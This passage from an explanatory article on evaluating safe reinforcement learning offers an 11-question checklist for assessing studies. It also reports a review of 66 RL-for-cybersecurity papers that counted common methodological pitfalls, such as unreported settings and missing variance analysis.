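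Coursey and colleagues state that they tested only algorithms that learn from their current policy's data, and considered only abrupt changes and limits on average cost. They leave open whether gradual changes require continual-learning methods, and acknowledge that Safe EWC's penalty can reduce task success.

### A checklist for reading or reporting a study

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that researchers report the exact test conditions, several measures besides success rate, a statistical analysis and a description of the failures. The questions below cover these points and the problems found above for a safety test with changing disturbances.

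1. Is the claim about one policy or about a training method, and which disturbances does it cover?
2. What does one unit of cost mean, does the total include training, and how does it compare with the budget?
3. What are the scores of a controller that does nothing and of one that ignores safety?
4. Does the safety limit restrict the controller in every condition, including after a fault?
5. Did all the controllers have the same safety target, information and tuning effort?
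6. Did the researchers test the new method without each of its main parts?
7. Do the error bars show variation between training runs, and are the results of each run available?
8. What happened in the worst run and the worst condition?
9. How did the controller learn that conditions had changed, and would it have that information in use?
10. Has anyone compared the simulator with the real system near the safety limit?
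11. Could someone else repeat the test from the published code, versions, settings, seeds and disturbance traces?

### The same problems in another field

Incomplete answers to such questions are common in research on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) examined 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 on tasks such as defending networks and detecting intrusions. They defined 11 pitfalls and had two reviewers check every paper for each one.

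| Pitfall | Fully present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 42% | 29% |
| Training settings not reported | 32% | 36% |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 58% | 9% |
| Changing conditions not handled | 35% | 20% |
| Gains may come from the environment's design instead of the learned policy | 23% | 27% |
| Oversimplified environment | 18% | 23% |

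Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8, or about three without partial cases. The reviewers initially agreed on 81.5% of their verdicts and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous. The sample consists of papers from leading venues or with many citations, so it doesn't represent the whole field. The percentages also can't be applied to drones or power grids, because attackers, unlike wind, adapt to a defence.

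A pitfall can still have similar effects. In a simulated network, McFadden and colleagues trained defenders that always moved before the attacker. The best possible score was zero, and the defenders averaged −17 when tested in the same order and −73 when the attacker moved first. Coursey and colleagues avoid some of the most common pitfalls by publishing their settings, learning curves and results from five training runs. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or more for stronger statistical claims.
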